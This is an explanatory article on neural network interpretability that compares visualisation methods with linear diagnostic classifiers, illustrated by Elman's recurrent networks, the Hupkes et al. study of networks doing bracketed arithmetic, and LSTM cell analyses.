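# Visualisation and diagnostic classifiers compared as ways of finding out what neural networks represent

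## The two methods and the questions they ask

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the constants in its arithmetic, until the outputs are good, but nobody chooses or documents what the intermediate numbers represent. Researchers use two families of methods to find out. Visualisation turns the numbers into a picture, or a set of examples, for a person to interpret. A diagnostic classifier, also called a probe, is a second, much smaller model that researchers train to predict one chosen property of the input from those numbers alone. Both methods are older than today's language models, but researchers now use them to study those models too.

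### Hidden states, units and activations

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from a made-up fragment of English. One of the test sentences was "boy who boys chase chases boy". The network takes in one word at a time, and after each word it computes 70 numbers from two things: the current word, and the 70 numbers it computed one word earlier. Networks of this type follow the rule

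hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ is the code for word number t, f is a fixed function that squashes each number into a limited range, and W, U and b are weights. The vector hₜ is the network's *hidden state* after word t. Each of its 70 coordinates is a *unit* (other papers write cell, neuron or channel), and the value that a unit takes on a given input is its *activation*.

The network computes its prediction from the hidden state, so the hidden state must contain anything the network will need later in the sentence. To predict "chases" rather than "chase" as the main verb, the network must retain the fact that the subject is singular through the words "who boys chase", which include a plural noun. Elman's network predicted correctly in sentences of this kind, so the 70 activations in its hidden state must encode the subject's number, but it is difficult to say where.

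A property may have its own unit in the network, but as Elman pointed out, this is not guaranteed. The network may instead use a *distributed code*, in which the property is spread over several units and no single unit shows it.

Larger networks have many layers, with a hidden state for every layer and every position in the input. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running hidden state called the *residual stream*. Researchers most often examine this stream.

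### Ways of looking

The simplest picture is a grid with one row per word, one column per unit and a colour for each activation. A person looks for columns that change when something in the sentence changes. In 2015 and 2016, researchers who examined recurrent networks unit by unit found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). One can also pick a unit first, run a large collection of inputs through the network, and list the inputs that activate the unit most. A reader then guesses what the listed inputs have in common.

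Both of these deal with one unit at a time. To see many at once, one has to reduce the hidden states to two dimensions. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds new axes, each a weighted sum of all the units, along which the hidden states vary most, and one then plots two of them. This is how Elman found the missing subject number. Along the second principal component, the path of a sentence with a singular subject differed from that of the same sentence with a plural subject from the first noun until the main verb, where the two paths met. He had to search for the right components, because PCA ranks axes by how much the hidden states vary along them, which need not match what a researcher cares about. The structure of relative clauses, for example, showed up in a plot of components 1 and 11, and a plot of only the top two would have missed it.

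*t-SNE*, the other common choice, plots each hidden state as a point on the plane so that near neighbours in the full space stay near neighbours in the picture. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues applied it to 2,000 images of handwritten digits and coloured the points by digit. After training, the ten digits formed clearly separate groups. But the groups were already there in a network with random weights, where on average about 84% of a point's six nearest neighbours showed the same digit. When they projected the raw pixels, the figure was 89%. Clear groups are therefore evidence about what the hidden states contain, but finding out how much of that is due to training requires a comparison with the untrained network.

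*Feature visualisation* creates a new input instead of using existing ones. For an image network, a program starts from an image, often noise, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the activation of the chosen unit, makes those changes, and repeats. The result is an image that activates the unit strongly, and a person has to say what it depicts. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce images that people find hard to recognise, so researchers add constraints that favour more natural ones. Part of what appears in the image therefore comes from the constraints.

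If a property has no unit of its own, looking at units will not reveal it, and a more recent technique tries to get round this by manufacturing better units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a model that learns, without any labels, to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues give the standard form. An encoder turns the hidden state h into a longer vector z = σ(W′h + b′), where σ is a simple nonlinear function; a decoder rebuilds h as Dz, the columns of D being the dictionary entries; and training minimises

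‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second sums the absolute values of the entries in z, which keeps most of them at zero on any one input, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The entries of z then serve as new units. They are unlabelled, so a person or, often now, another language model has to examine the inputs that activate each unit and propose what it represents. In that sense a sparse autoencoder belongs with visualisation, because it provides better units to interpret but doesn't interpret them.

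### The diagnostic classifier

A diagnostic classifier starts from the property. The researcher freezes the network, so that its weights no longer change, runs many inputs through it, and stores for each one the hidden state h together with the correct label y, for example "singular" or "plural". Some of these pairs serve to fit the classifier

softmax(Wh + b),

in which W and b are new weights, belonging to the classifier and not to the network. The product Wh + b gives one score per possible label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Fitting means choosing W and b so that the correct labels receive high probability (in technical terms, minimising the cross-entropy). The remaining pairs, which the classifier has not met, serve to measure its accuracy.

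Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare the probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without changing it. They write that putting a probe at every layer amounts to asking "Is there any information about factor ___ present in this part of the model?", where the researcher chooses the factor.

In an early case, *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested what information is kept when a model compresses a whole sentence into one vector. They took 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia, used 150,000 to train their classifiers and kept 25,000 for the final test. One task was to predict from a sentence's vector which of eight length brackets the sentence fell into. Always guessing the most common bracket gives 20.1% accuracy. With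 vectors from a sufficiently large recurrent network, the classifiers reached 82% to 87%.

Surprisingly, vectors made by averaging a sentence's word vectors also gave 45% to 65% accuracy, although averaging should discard the number of words. Adi and colleagues replaced all the words with random ones, and accuracy fell only slightly, so words typical of long sentences were not the main reason. The classifier had shown that the averaged vectors contained information about length, but it took a plot to explain how. The plot showed that longer sentences had shorter vectors. This happens because the numbers in word vectors scatter around zero, so averaging more of them gives a result closer to zero.

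The labels need as much care as the classifier. In another task from Adi and colleagues, the classifier received a sentence vector and a word vector and had to decide whether the word occurred in the sentence. When the words in the "no" examples were drawn at random from the whole corpus, the models tended to ignore the sentence and memorise which words went with "yes" and which with "no". They therefore drew each "no" word from the words that were a "yes" for another sentence.

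Nearly everyone uses a *linear* classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the units and compares it with a threshold; softmax(Wh + b) is the version for several labels. One practical reason, mentioned by Alain and Bengio, is that the fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a false optimum. The more important reason is that a powerful classifier could work out the property itself from raw material in the hidden state, so high accuracy would not necessarily show that the network represents that property. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) chose a linear model because it should only read out what is present. Their study of networks doing arithmetic, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, gave the diagnostic classifier its name.

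Alain and Bengio add an argument from information theory. In an ordinary layered network, each layer is computed entirely from the one before it, so it cannot hold more information about the correct answer than that layer, and no layer can hold more than the input. However, the answer can become more or less accessible from layer to layer. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same image file as rows of hexadecimal digits. The printout contains the same information, but a person could not quickly recognise a lion from it. A linear classifier is one way to measure accessibility, and a sensible one, because the last step of such a network is itself a linear classifier. A low score can mean either that the property is absent or that it is present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

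The method has changed little for current models. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues showed scenes of simple objects to three vision-language models and asked whether each scene contained, say, a blue sphere. Linear classifiers trained on the residual stream could identify the sphere's size and material and the colours of the background objects with accuracy close to the maximum, though the question had mentioned none of these. The researchers kept all questions about an image, and all distorted copies of it, together in either the training set or the test set, so that a classifier could not score well by recognising a scene from training.

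### A toy example

An example with four data points is enough to show what each method misses. Suppose a hidden state has two units that each mix two yes-or-no properties of the input, a and b, coded as 0 or 1, so that h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Does a differ from b? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | no |

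Someone who inspects the units one by one will not find a, because a could be 0 or 1 either when h₁ is 1 or when h₂ is 0. The code is distributed across two units, the fewest possible. But (h₁ + h₂)/2 equals a in every row, so a linear classifier trained on labels for a gets all four cases right. A classifier for b can do the same, since (h₁ − h₂)/2 always equals b.

On a scatter plot with h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical axis, the four cases sit at the corners of a diamond. The four groups are easy to see, and colouring the points by the property in the last column shows that the "yes" cases are at the top and bottom and the "no" cases at the left and right. No linear classifier can separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, because that would take a straight line with both "yes" points on one side and both "no" points on the other. The point (1, 0) is halfway between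 the two "yes" points and also halfway between the two "no" points. If two points are on the same side of a line, the point halfway between them is on that side too, so (1, 0) would have to be on both sides of the line, which is impossible.

A line can classify at most three of the four cases correctly, by cutting off one corner, which gives 75% accuracy if all four are equally frequent. Fitting by cross-entropy does worse, because the optimum on these points has every weight at zero and gives even odds for every input. But the hidden state determines the answer completely, and the answer is visible in a single unit, since h₂ is zero exactly when a and b agree. A researcher who had only the classifier's score might well conclude that the network had lost the information.

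The plot worked well here partly because there were only two units to draw. With 70 units, let alone thousands, the researcher has to choose a projection, which may flatten the diamond. The plot also doesn't provide names for the groups.

A sparse autoencoder can rewrite the same four points exactly using a dictionary of two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), because every hidden state is a times the first plus b times the second. One new unit then stands for a and the other for b. If the dictionary has a third entry, however, the sparsity penalty is lower when that entry represents the case where both properties hold. With all entries of length 1, as is usual, the penalty for (2, 0) is 2 if it has its own entry and about 2.8 if it is built from the other two. The new units then stand for "only a", "only b" and "both", which is a correct description of the data but not the one the researcher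 had in mind.

### Origins, and the contrast to test

Visualisation was the earlier method. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, grouped hidden states by similarity and found that they encoded the whole path the network had taken through a sequence. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, did the same with a network of 150 hidden units that had learnt to predict the next word in two- and three-word sentences. He fixed its weights, ran some 27,000 words through it, averaged the hidden states for each of the 29 different words, and arranged the averages in a tree. Nouns and verbs fell on separate branches, and the nouns divided further into animate and inanimate, although the codes for the words contained no information about these classes.

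A colleague, Tony Plate, warned Elman that averaging could produce such groups without any learning, because words of the same class occur in similar contexts. So Elman also clustered all the individual hidden states, and no occurrence of a word appeared on another word's branch. This ruled out averaging as the explanation, though running an untrained network would have tested the role of learning more directly.

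Diagnostic classifiers followed about 25 years later. Barez and colleagues trace them to several papers from 2015 onwards, including ones by Alain and Bengio and by Adi and colleagues.

Elman could discover that the network distinguished animate nouns from inanimate ones without suspecting it in advance, but he had to recognise the distinction when he saw it and name the branches himself. Adi and colleagues had to choose sentence length beforehand and have the correct lengths at hand, but they got a percentage that anybody can recompute and compare across models. The contrast to test is that visualisation requires no prior hypothesis but depends on a person's judgement, which may be wrong, while a diagnostic classifier requires a hypothesis and labels, and returns a number. Barez and colleagues draw the same distinction, recommending sparse autoencoders for finding out which features exist,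 and supervised methods such as linear classifiers once the researcher knows what to look for.

Neither method shows whether a network uses the information it represents. Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that a diagnostic classifier measures only whether information is available in a hidden state. The colours of the background objects were available, for example, but had no bearing on whether there was a blue sphere. A scatter plot coloured by background colour would have explained no better how the models arrived at "yes".

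## One small network studied with both methods

Arithmetic is good for comparing the two methods because anyone can write down what a network should track at each point in a sum. Hupkes and colleagues trained small networks to work out sums with nested brackets, and tried to find out how they did it. Visualisation was enough to explain a network with two units but gave only hints about one with 15, so the researchers turned to diagnostic classifiers.

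### Sums as sentences

The language in the study has 25 words: the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus, and an opening and a closing bracket. Every operation in a sentence has its own pair of brackets, as in (10 − (5 + 3)), and the meaning of the sentence is its numerical result, here 2. A network has to use the brackets because their placement can change the result when a sentence includes subtraction. For example, (8 − (5 − 7)) is 10, but ((8 − 5) − 7) is −4.

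Hupkes and colleagues name each set of sentences by how many numbers a sentence in it contains, so L5 is the set of all sums of five numbers. They trained the networks on 3,000 sums from each of L1, L2, L4, L5 and L7 and tested them on every length from L1 to L9, so sums of three, six, eight and nine numbers appeared only in the test. Each word enters a network as a pair of coordinates, which start out random and change during training along with the other weights.

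### Two units

The smaller network is tree-shaped (a *recursive* neural network), and it doesn't have to discover which words belong together. A separate program follows the brackets and applies the same small function to each pair, starting from the innermost:

p = tanh(W[x₁; x₂; x₃] + b).

Here x₁ and x₃ are the vectors for the left and right operand, x₂ is the vector for plus or minus, and tanh maps each coordinate to between −1 and 1. The result p has two coordinates, like a word vector, so it can serve as an operand for the next pair of brackets. During training the network processed two sums at a time, and an extra classifier on top was trained to predict whether the first was smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. Six of the eight trained networks got 98% to 99% of these comparisons right, and the other two performed at chance.

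The matrix W consists of three blocks, one for each input, so the product in the formula is a sum, Px₁ + Qx₂ + Rx₃. This allowed Hupkes and colleagues to draw the computation in three steps, which they call project, sum and squash. Before the first step, the vectors for the numbers lie along a diagonal line in no apparent order. P and R move them onto two other lines, almost at right angles to each other, where they are well organised. Q sends plus and minus in roughly opposite directions. The total of the three projections and b is far outside the range of tanh in one coordinate and inside it in the other, and the operator determines which is which. Squashing then brings the large coordinate back to about 1, so every expression whose last operation is an addition lies on the vertical line x = 1, and every expression whose last operation is a subtraction lies on the horizontal line y = 1.

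A simplified version with round numbers shows why this arrangement gives correct answers. Let a and b be the two operands divided by 100. Suppose that P places the left operand at (a, a) and R places the right operand at (−b, b), on two diagonals at right angles. Their sum is (a − b, a + b), so the first coordinate holds the answer to the subtraction and the second holds the answer to the addition. Suppose also that plus adds 3 to the first coordinate and minus adds 3 to the second. Since tanh(3) is 0.995, the coordinate that receives the 3 ends up near 1 whatever the operands were, which removes the unwanted answer. Tanh hardly changes the other coordinate, because it is small. For (2 + 3), the network computes (2.99, 0.05), which tanh turns into (0.995, 0.05), representing 5. For (5 − (2 + 3)), it computes (0, 3.1), which becomes (0, 0.996), representing 0.

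The network has to be able to use the result as an operand again, although the result now lies on a different line from the words. This works in the simplified version because, on either line, the two coordinates always add up to about 1 plus the answer, so one matrix can extract the answer from both. Hupkes and colleagues saw the same thing when they plotted 2,000 sums of nine numbers. P and R mapped these results onto the same two lines as the single numbers. Small errors accumulate, however, and the network performs worse as the brackets nest more deeply.

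Visualisation works about as well here as it ever does. The drawings show what happens to any input at every step, and a reader can check them with a ruler. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The network has only two units, so there is no need to choose a projection. The brackets also dictate the order of operations, so Hupkes and colleagues already knew what the network computed at each step and only had to find out how.

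### Fifteen units

The second network gets no such help and reads the sum from left to right, one word at a time. Each bracket counts as a word, so a sum of nine numbers is 33 words long. After the last word, a weighted sum of the hidden state gives the answer. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks of Elman's type and 20 *gated recurrent units* (GRUs), all with 15 units. The simple networks did poorly, and it remained unclear whether they had learned anything about the structure of the sums. Most of the GRUs did well, and their error rose slowly as the sums got longer. Hupkes and colleagues analysed the best GRU.

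A GRU has two additional sets of numbers, called gates, which control how much of the old hidden state survives. At each word it computes

h̃ₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + U(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)

hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ h̃ₜ,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The update gate z and the reset gate r have one value between 0 and 1 for every unit, and the network computes these values from the current word and the previous hidden state. If a unit's update gate is close to 1, the unit keeps its old activation. If it is close to 0, the unit takes on the new candidate value h̃ₜ.

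Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei had found interpretable units in a language model by plotting activations, and Hupkes and colleagues tried the same on their best GRU. They drew a coloured grid of the 15 activations for each of three sums. Units 1 and 12 changed sharply whenever the network had to switch from adding to subtracting. Unit 15 seemed to respond to a minus in the input, but also to other things, and unit 10 was possibly tracking how far the effect of a minus extends. Below the grid they drew each unit's weight in computing the answer. Unit 1 had a negative weight, and unit 12 was hardly involved.

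These are reasonable guesses, but three sums are too few to confirm them. Beside each word in the plots, Hupkes and colleagues had also printed whether a particular strategy would be adding or subtracting at that point. Units 1 and 12 stood out because they matched this column. So even here, visual inspection depended on a hypothesis, and a reader who saw only the 15 columns of colour might not have noticed those two units.

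They also plotted how often each gate was saturated, meaning below 0.1 or above 0.9. Some update gates were often above 0.9, so their units act as memory, and a few of these gates were above 0.9 more often in longer sums. Several reset gates were often below 0.1. Hupkes and colleagues take a unit with both gates near 0 to depend on the current word alone, but this doesn't quite follow from the formula. A unit's reset gate only stops that unit's old activation from entering the candidate values, and the old activations of the other 14 units can still enter them. They admit that such statistics are not easy to interpret.

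They argue that nobody can inspect units over a large number of examples, so conclusions from visualisation cover small parts of the network's behaviour and are usually qualitative. Plots of single units also miss distributed codes, and they mislead when one unit encodes several things at once. They add that all these problems get worse with more units. However, the point about distributed codes doesn't apply to PCA plots such as Elman's, and the study contains no PCA or t-SNE plot of the GRU.

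### Two ways to do a sum

Hupkes and colleagues needed hypotheses about what the GRU might be tracking before they could use diagnostic classifiers. They wrote two possible strategies as short programs.

The *recursive strategy* works out each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, the program puts the current result and operator on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed, and starts again from 0. When the bracket closes, the program retrieves both and uses the operator to combine the earlier result with the bracket's value.

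The *cumulative strategy* keeps a single running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It doesn't need to store any other result, but it must track whether the next number should be added or subtracted, which Hupkes and colleagues call the *mode*. A minus reverses the mode and a plus leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket saves the current mode on a stack, and the matching closing bracket restores it.

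Here are both strategies for (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), with the values after each word:

| Word | Recursive result | Cumulative result | Mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ( | 0 | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | − |
| − | 2 | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | + |
| ) | −1 | 6 | − |
| + | −1 | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | −1 | + |

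After the 3, the recursive result is −1, the value of the bracket (2 − 3) on its own. The cumulative result is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, because the first minus makes the 2 negative and the second makes the 3 positive. Both strategies give −1 in the end, but their results differ after eight of the 13 words.

Each column of the table is a sequence of labels. The GRU produces a hidden state after every word, so this sum provides 13 hidden states, each labelled with the recursive result, the cumulative result and the mode. The programs can label any number of sums this way, automatically and without mistakes. Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear model for each column. Only the model for the mode is strictly a classifier. The other two predict a number, as a weighted sum of the 15 activations plus a constant.

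### What the classifiers found

The mode was easy to decode, with accuracy between 0.98 and 1.0 for sums of up to five numbers and 0.93 for sums of nine. That accuracy would be hard to reach while ignoring the brackets. In the sum above, for instance, a rule based on the most recent operator alone gives the correct mode at only eight of the 13 words.

The cumulative result was also much easier to decode than the recursive one. Over 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the correlation between the decoded values and the correct ones was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive strategy, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 90% and 27% of the variation, respectively. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU is unlikely to follow a fully recursive strategy with a stack of stored results, and that it roughly follows the cumulative one.

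They then plotted the decoded values word by word for two randomly chosen sums, alongside the correct ones. The correct cumulative result stays the same during brackets and operators and jumps at each number, but the decoded value changed a little at every word. Hupkes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the GRU takes in information more gradually than their program does. Plotting the classifier's output revealed this pattern, which the correlation of 0.95 alone would not have shown.

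### Does the inference hold?

The two strategies give the same intermediate results on fully left-branching sums, such as ((5 − 3) + 7), because all the brackets open before the first number. The recursive program therefore stores only zeros and plus signs, and when a bracket closes, it adds the current result to 0, which changes nothing. The cumulative program only restores a plus. In this example, both produce 0, 0, 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 9, 9. The same holds for left-branching sums of any length, so the excellent fit of the cumulative classifiers on these sums supports either strategy equally well.

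The difference between 0.95 and 0.52 has to come from other sums. There are 1,430 ways to bracket a sum of nine numbers, and only one is fully left-branching. The strategies should differ most on sums that branch to the right, such as (3 + (4 − (5 + (1 + −3)))), where the recursive program starts again from 0 at every new bracket. But the classifiers for the cumulative strategy did badly on fully right-branching sums, so the evidence for that strategy comes from sums that mix left and right branching.

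The GRU itself also does badly on right-branching sums, which makes a low classifier score on them hard to interpret. The labels are the values that a faultless program would have. If the GRU follows the cumulative strategy but makes mistakes, its hidden states contain a wrong total, and a classifier tested against the correct total will get a low score. Taken alone, a low score could equally mean that the GRU does something else on these sums.

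Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema interpreted this result in opposite ways in two versions of the study. *Diagnostic Classifiers* (2016), the workshop version, treats it as expected, since left-branching sums need only local processing and right-branching ones put a load on the stack. The full study calls it *inconsistent* with the cumulative strategy. The later reading fits the program better. A left-branching sum of nine numbers opens with eight brackets, so the program stores eight signs and needs them again throughout the calculation. In a right-branching sum, all the brackets close at the end, when there is nothing left to add, so the stored signs make no difference. If the GRU worked like the program, right-branching sums should be easier. To interpret a diagnostic classifier's score, researchers still have to work out what their hypothesis predicts.

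The low score for the recursive strategy also does not show that the recursive results are absent, since a linear model can miss information that is present, as in the toy example. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe did poorly at predicting the number that a language model was about to write at each step of its reasoning, while a small neural network reached about 92% on the same hidden states. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a diagnostic classifier from an earlier study by Kudo and colleagues recovered one of the numbers in the question with an accuracy of only 0.59, although the number was certainly present. Comparing prompts that differed in a single element recovered it every time.

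Hupkes and colleagues don't report how well the same classifiers do on an untrained GRU. Even a network with random weights retains some trace of recent words, and a linear model may be able to estimate a rough total from that. In her later dissertation, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (2020), Hupkes argues that comparing hypotheses, as this study did, is one way round the problem that a classifier may compute part of the result itself. The comparison helps only if both sets of labels are equally easy to produce from a general-purpose memory, and here they probably aren't. The cumulative result never changes by more than 10 from one word to the next, while the recursive result drops to 0 whenever a bracket opens and can jump by much more when one closes. A memory that changes gradually would therefore make the cumulative labels easier to predict, with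 or without training. Testing an untrained network would have shown how large this advantage is. It seems unlikely to account for everything, because the mode depends on the brackets in a way that a fading memory of recent words wouldn't capture. Control tasks, which measure how much a classifier can learn by itself, only appeared in 2019.

The study also contains no intervention, so it doesn't show that the GRU uses the total that the classifier decodes. A simple experiment could have tested this. After the 3 in the worked example, the cumulative result is 6. One could shift the hidden state until the classifier decodes 8, then let the GRU process the remaining words. If the GRU subtracts the 7 from this total, its answer should change from −1 to 1. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), which Hupkes and Zuidema co-wrote, reports this kind of intervention on grammatical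 number in a language model.

A weaker test would have been possible without changing anything. The GRU's output layer is already a linear model that extracts the answer from the hidden state after the last word. If the GRU keeps a running total in a constant form, applying this layer halfway through the input should give that total. This needs no new training, so nobody could object that the classifier had learned the task itself. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test on LLaMA 3.2-3B, a transformer, but across layers instead of words. The model's output layer, applied to hidden states partway through the network, ranked the intermediate result of the calculation first in 2,799 of 4,401 prompts (63.6%). At least in these cases, the hidden states contain the intermediate result in a form that the output layer can extract.

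### A shortcut for minus signs

The problem with right-branching sums led Hupkes to refine the cumulative strategy in her dissertation. The original program stores the mode at every opening bracket, but this is only necessary when a minus precedes the bracket, because a bracket after a plus doesn't change the mode. For ((((3 − 1) − −5) − 4) − 2), the original program stores four plus signs and the refined version stores nothing, which would explain why left-branching sums are easy for the networks.

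A network that uses this shortcut has to track whether it is currently inside a bracket that follows a minus, and how many brackets must still close before it is outside again. Hupkes trained classifiers for both properties and applied them to all her trained GRUs and to 20 networks of another gated design, the LSTM, rather than only to the best network. The classifiers found the first property in virtually all of them and predicted the second with very low error. These results make the shortcut more plausible, but the shortcut doesn't fully explain the difficulty with right-branching sums, because even the shorter stack is of no use there until after the last number. The networks may struggle because they have to keep count anyway, since the input so far doesn't show whether another number will follow. If the networks use the shortcut, right-branching sums containing only plus signs should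 be easy, but Hupkes doesn't report a separate test of these.

She then looked at where the GRU stores the first property. A picture of the classifier's weights suggested a distributed code, with large weights on several units. But when she kept one weight at a time and set the rest to zero, she found a single unit that predicted the property almost perfectly by itself. The LSTM also had such a unit. The large weights on other units were misleading because a classifier may spread its weight over several units that carry the same information.

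This result partly supports visual inspection as a method. One unit was devoted almost entirely to one of the properties that mattered most for the cumulative strategy, and something similar had appeared in the coloured grids, where unit 10 seemed to follow the extent of a minus. A person could have found such a unit by eye, but not learned from three sums that it was right nearly every time. It's also doubtful whether anyone would have looked for "inside a bracket that follows a minus" before the cumulative strategy had made that property interesting.

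The classifiers also gave clearer results for the gates than the saturation plots had. Hupkes found that the properties related to minus signs were much easier to decode from the gates of the best GRU than the mode itself was, and that no single gate value was enough. The running total was almost impossible to decode from the gates, as one would expect if they control the flow of information and don't store the total. This result is also a modest check on the method, because it shows that such a classifier doesn't find a running total everywhere.

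### The claim about larger networks

In the abstract of the full study, Hupkes and colleagues argue that diagnostic classification, "unlike most visualisation techniques", scales up to larger and deeper recurrent networks that deal with real data. This was a prediction, since they write later in the paper that they had not yet experimented with deeper networks, more units or realistic tasks, and that classifiers could "arguably" prove very useful there.

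Their experiments give it only limited support. Visual inspection worked for the network with two units and fell short for the one with 15, but the number of units was not the only difference. The tree-shaped network was given the structure of the sum, while the GRU had to work it out from the brackets. The GRU also has gates, and nobody knew beforehand which operations it would carry out or when. Some of the difficulty would have remained even in a GRU with two units.

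There is still good reason to expect classifiers to cope better than visualisation with large networks. A linear classifier has 16 adjustable numbers for 15 units and 4,001 for 4,000 units, and a computer can fit them automatically, whereas a person inspecting the larger network one unit at a time has 4,000 plots to read. But classifiers also need labels, which are harder to produce for some tasks. For sums, a program of about a dozen lines supplies the correct value after every word, and two candidate strategies were easy to think of. For machine translation, which the paper suggests as a next step, nobody can write down what a network should be holding in memory halfway through a sentence. Hupkes acknowledges in her dissertation that the need for a hypothesis makes diagnostic classifiers unsuitable for open-ended exploration.

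## What people find by looking, and how well they read what they see

Researchers who study networks trained on novels or source code rarely have ready-made hypotheses like the two strategies for sums, so they often begin by looking at the hidden states. They have made discoveries this way, but when researchers tested how well people understand what they see, the results were less impressive.

### Cells for quotes, brackets and line length

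Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of a text. They used Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, with about 3.3 million characters, and the source code of the Linux kernel, with about 6.2 million. They looked most closely at LSTMs, which have a memory vector c in addition to the hidden state h. After each character, an LSTM computes

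cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ).

Each coordinate of c is a memory cell. The forget gate f controls how much of a cell's old content stays, the input gate i controls how much of the new candidate g enters, and the output gate o controls how much of the content appears in the hidden state.

To find out what a cell does, Karpathy and colleagues printed a passage and coloured each character by the cell's value at that point, from red for −1 to blue for +1. One cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly until the next line break. Their copy of *War and Peace* has a line break about every 70 characters, so tracking the position in the line helps predict the next break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside code comments, or inside the brackets after an "if". One grew stronger as the code's indentation deepened.

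The cell for quotation marks stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, which was surprising because training traced each prediction error back through only the preceding 100 characters to adjust the weights. No error signal could directly link a closing quotation mark to an opening one further back. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells first develop on short quotations and then also work on longer ones.

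One clear picture was enough for this discovery because the open question was whether such cells ever form during ordinary training on real text. It was already easy to write the weights for a quote detector by hand, but training might never have produced them.

The network's predictions also indicate that it retains information over long distances. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a model that predicts each character from only the previous 20. On closing braces in the Linux code, the LSTM was only slightly better when the opening brace was at most 20 characters back. Its advantage grew as the distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The comparison doesn't show which cells are responsible.

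Karpathy and colleagues also drew the gate-saturation plots that Hupkes and colleagues later used for their GRU. Each gate is a point, placed by how often its value is above 0.9 (horizontal axis) and how often it is below 0.1 (vertical axis). Several forget gates were in the bottom right corner, meaning that they were almost always above 0.9 and their cells lost little of their content from one character to the next. No forget gate was in the top left corner, so no cell depended on the current input alone. In the first layer, most gates were near the origin, meaning that they rarely reached either extreme, and Karpathy and colleagues could not explain why.

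The threshold of 0.9 is low for a claim about long memory. If a forget gate stays at 0.9 and nothing new enters the cell, 12% of the content is left after 20 characters. To keep half of it over 230 characters, the gate would have to stay at about 0.997. Gates at 0.9 and 0.997 would be in the same corner of the plot, so readers can use the plot to find candidates for long memory but not to confirm them.

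Their interpretation of the GRU has a similar weakness. In their notation, an update gate near 0 keeps the old activation, the reverse of the formula given earlier. They found that first-layer update gates were rarely below 0.1 and reset gates almost never above 0.9, and concluded that this layer barely uses the previous hidden state. But gates that stayed at 0.5 would also match these findings, and an update gate at 0.5 keeps half of the old activation.

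### Searching for similar hidden states

Coloured text shows one unit at a time, so it misses distributed codes. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a program that finds units that are active together on a phrase. It displays a text and, above it, a line for each unit showing its activation at each word. The user marks a phrase such as "a little prince" and sets a threshold, say 0.3. The program then selects the set S₁ of all units whose activation is at least 0.3 on every marked word. The user can also require that these units be below the threshold just before or after the phrase, which removes units that are on for much longer.

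Next, the program searches the whole dataset for other stretches of text with a similar pattern. For each candidate, it finds the set S₂ of units that are on throughout, then ranks the candidates by the number of units in both sets, |S₁ ∩ S₂|. Ties go to candidates with fewer additional active units. The user sees the 50 best matches and can colour their words by part of speech or any other annotation.

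Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a two-layer, 650-unit LSTM trained to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", all the matches they show were other noun phrases, which began with different words. When they selected "has invited", they got the beginnings of other verb phrases. The network had never received labels for phrase types.

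They point out that the tool can't confirm such a hypothesis, so they followed up outside it. They computed the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus and plotted these sets using PCA. The two types of phrase separated in the plot. Since the phrases were already labelled, a diagnostic classifier could have measured how well they separated.

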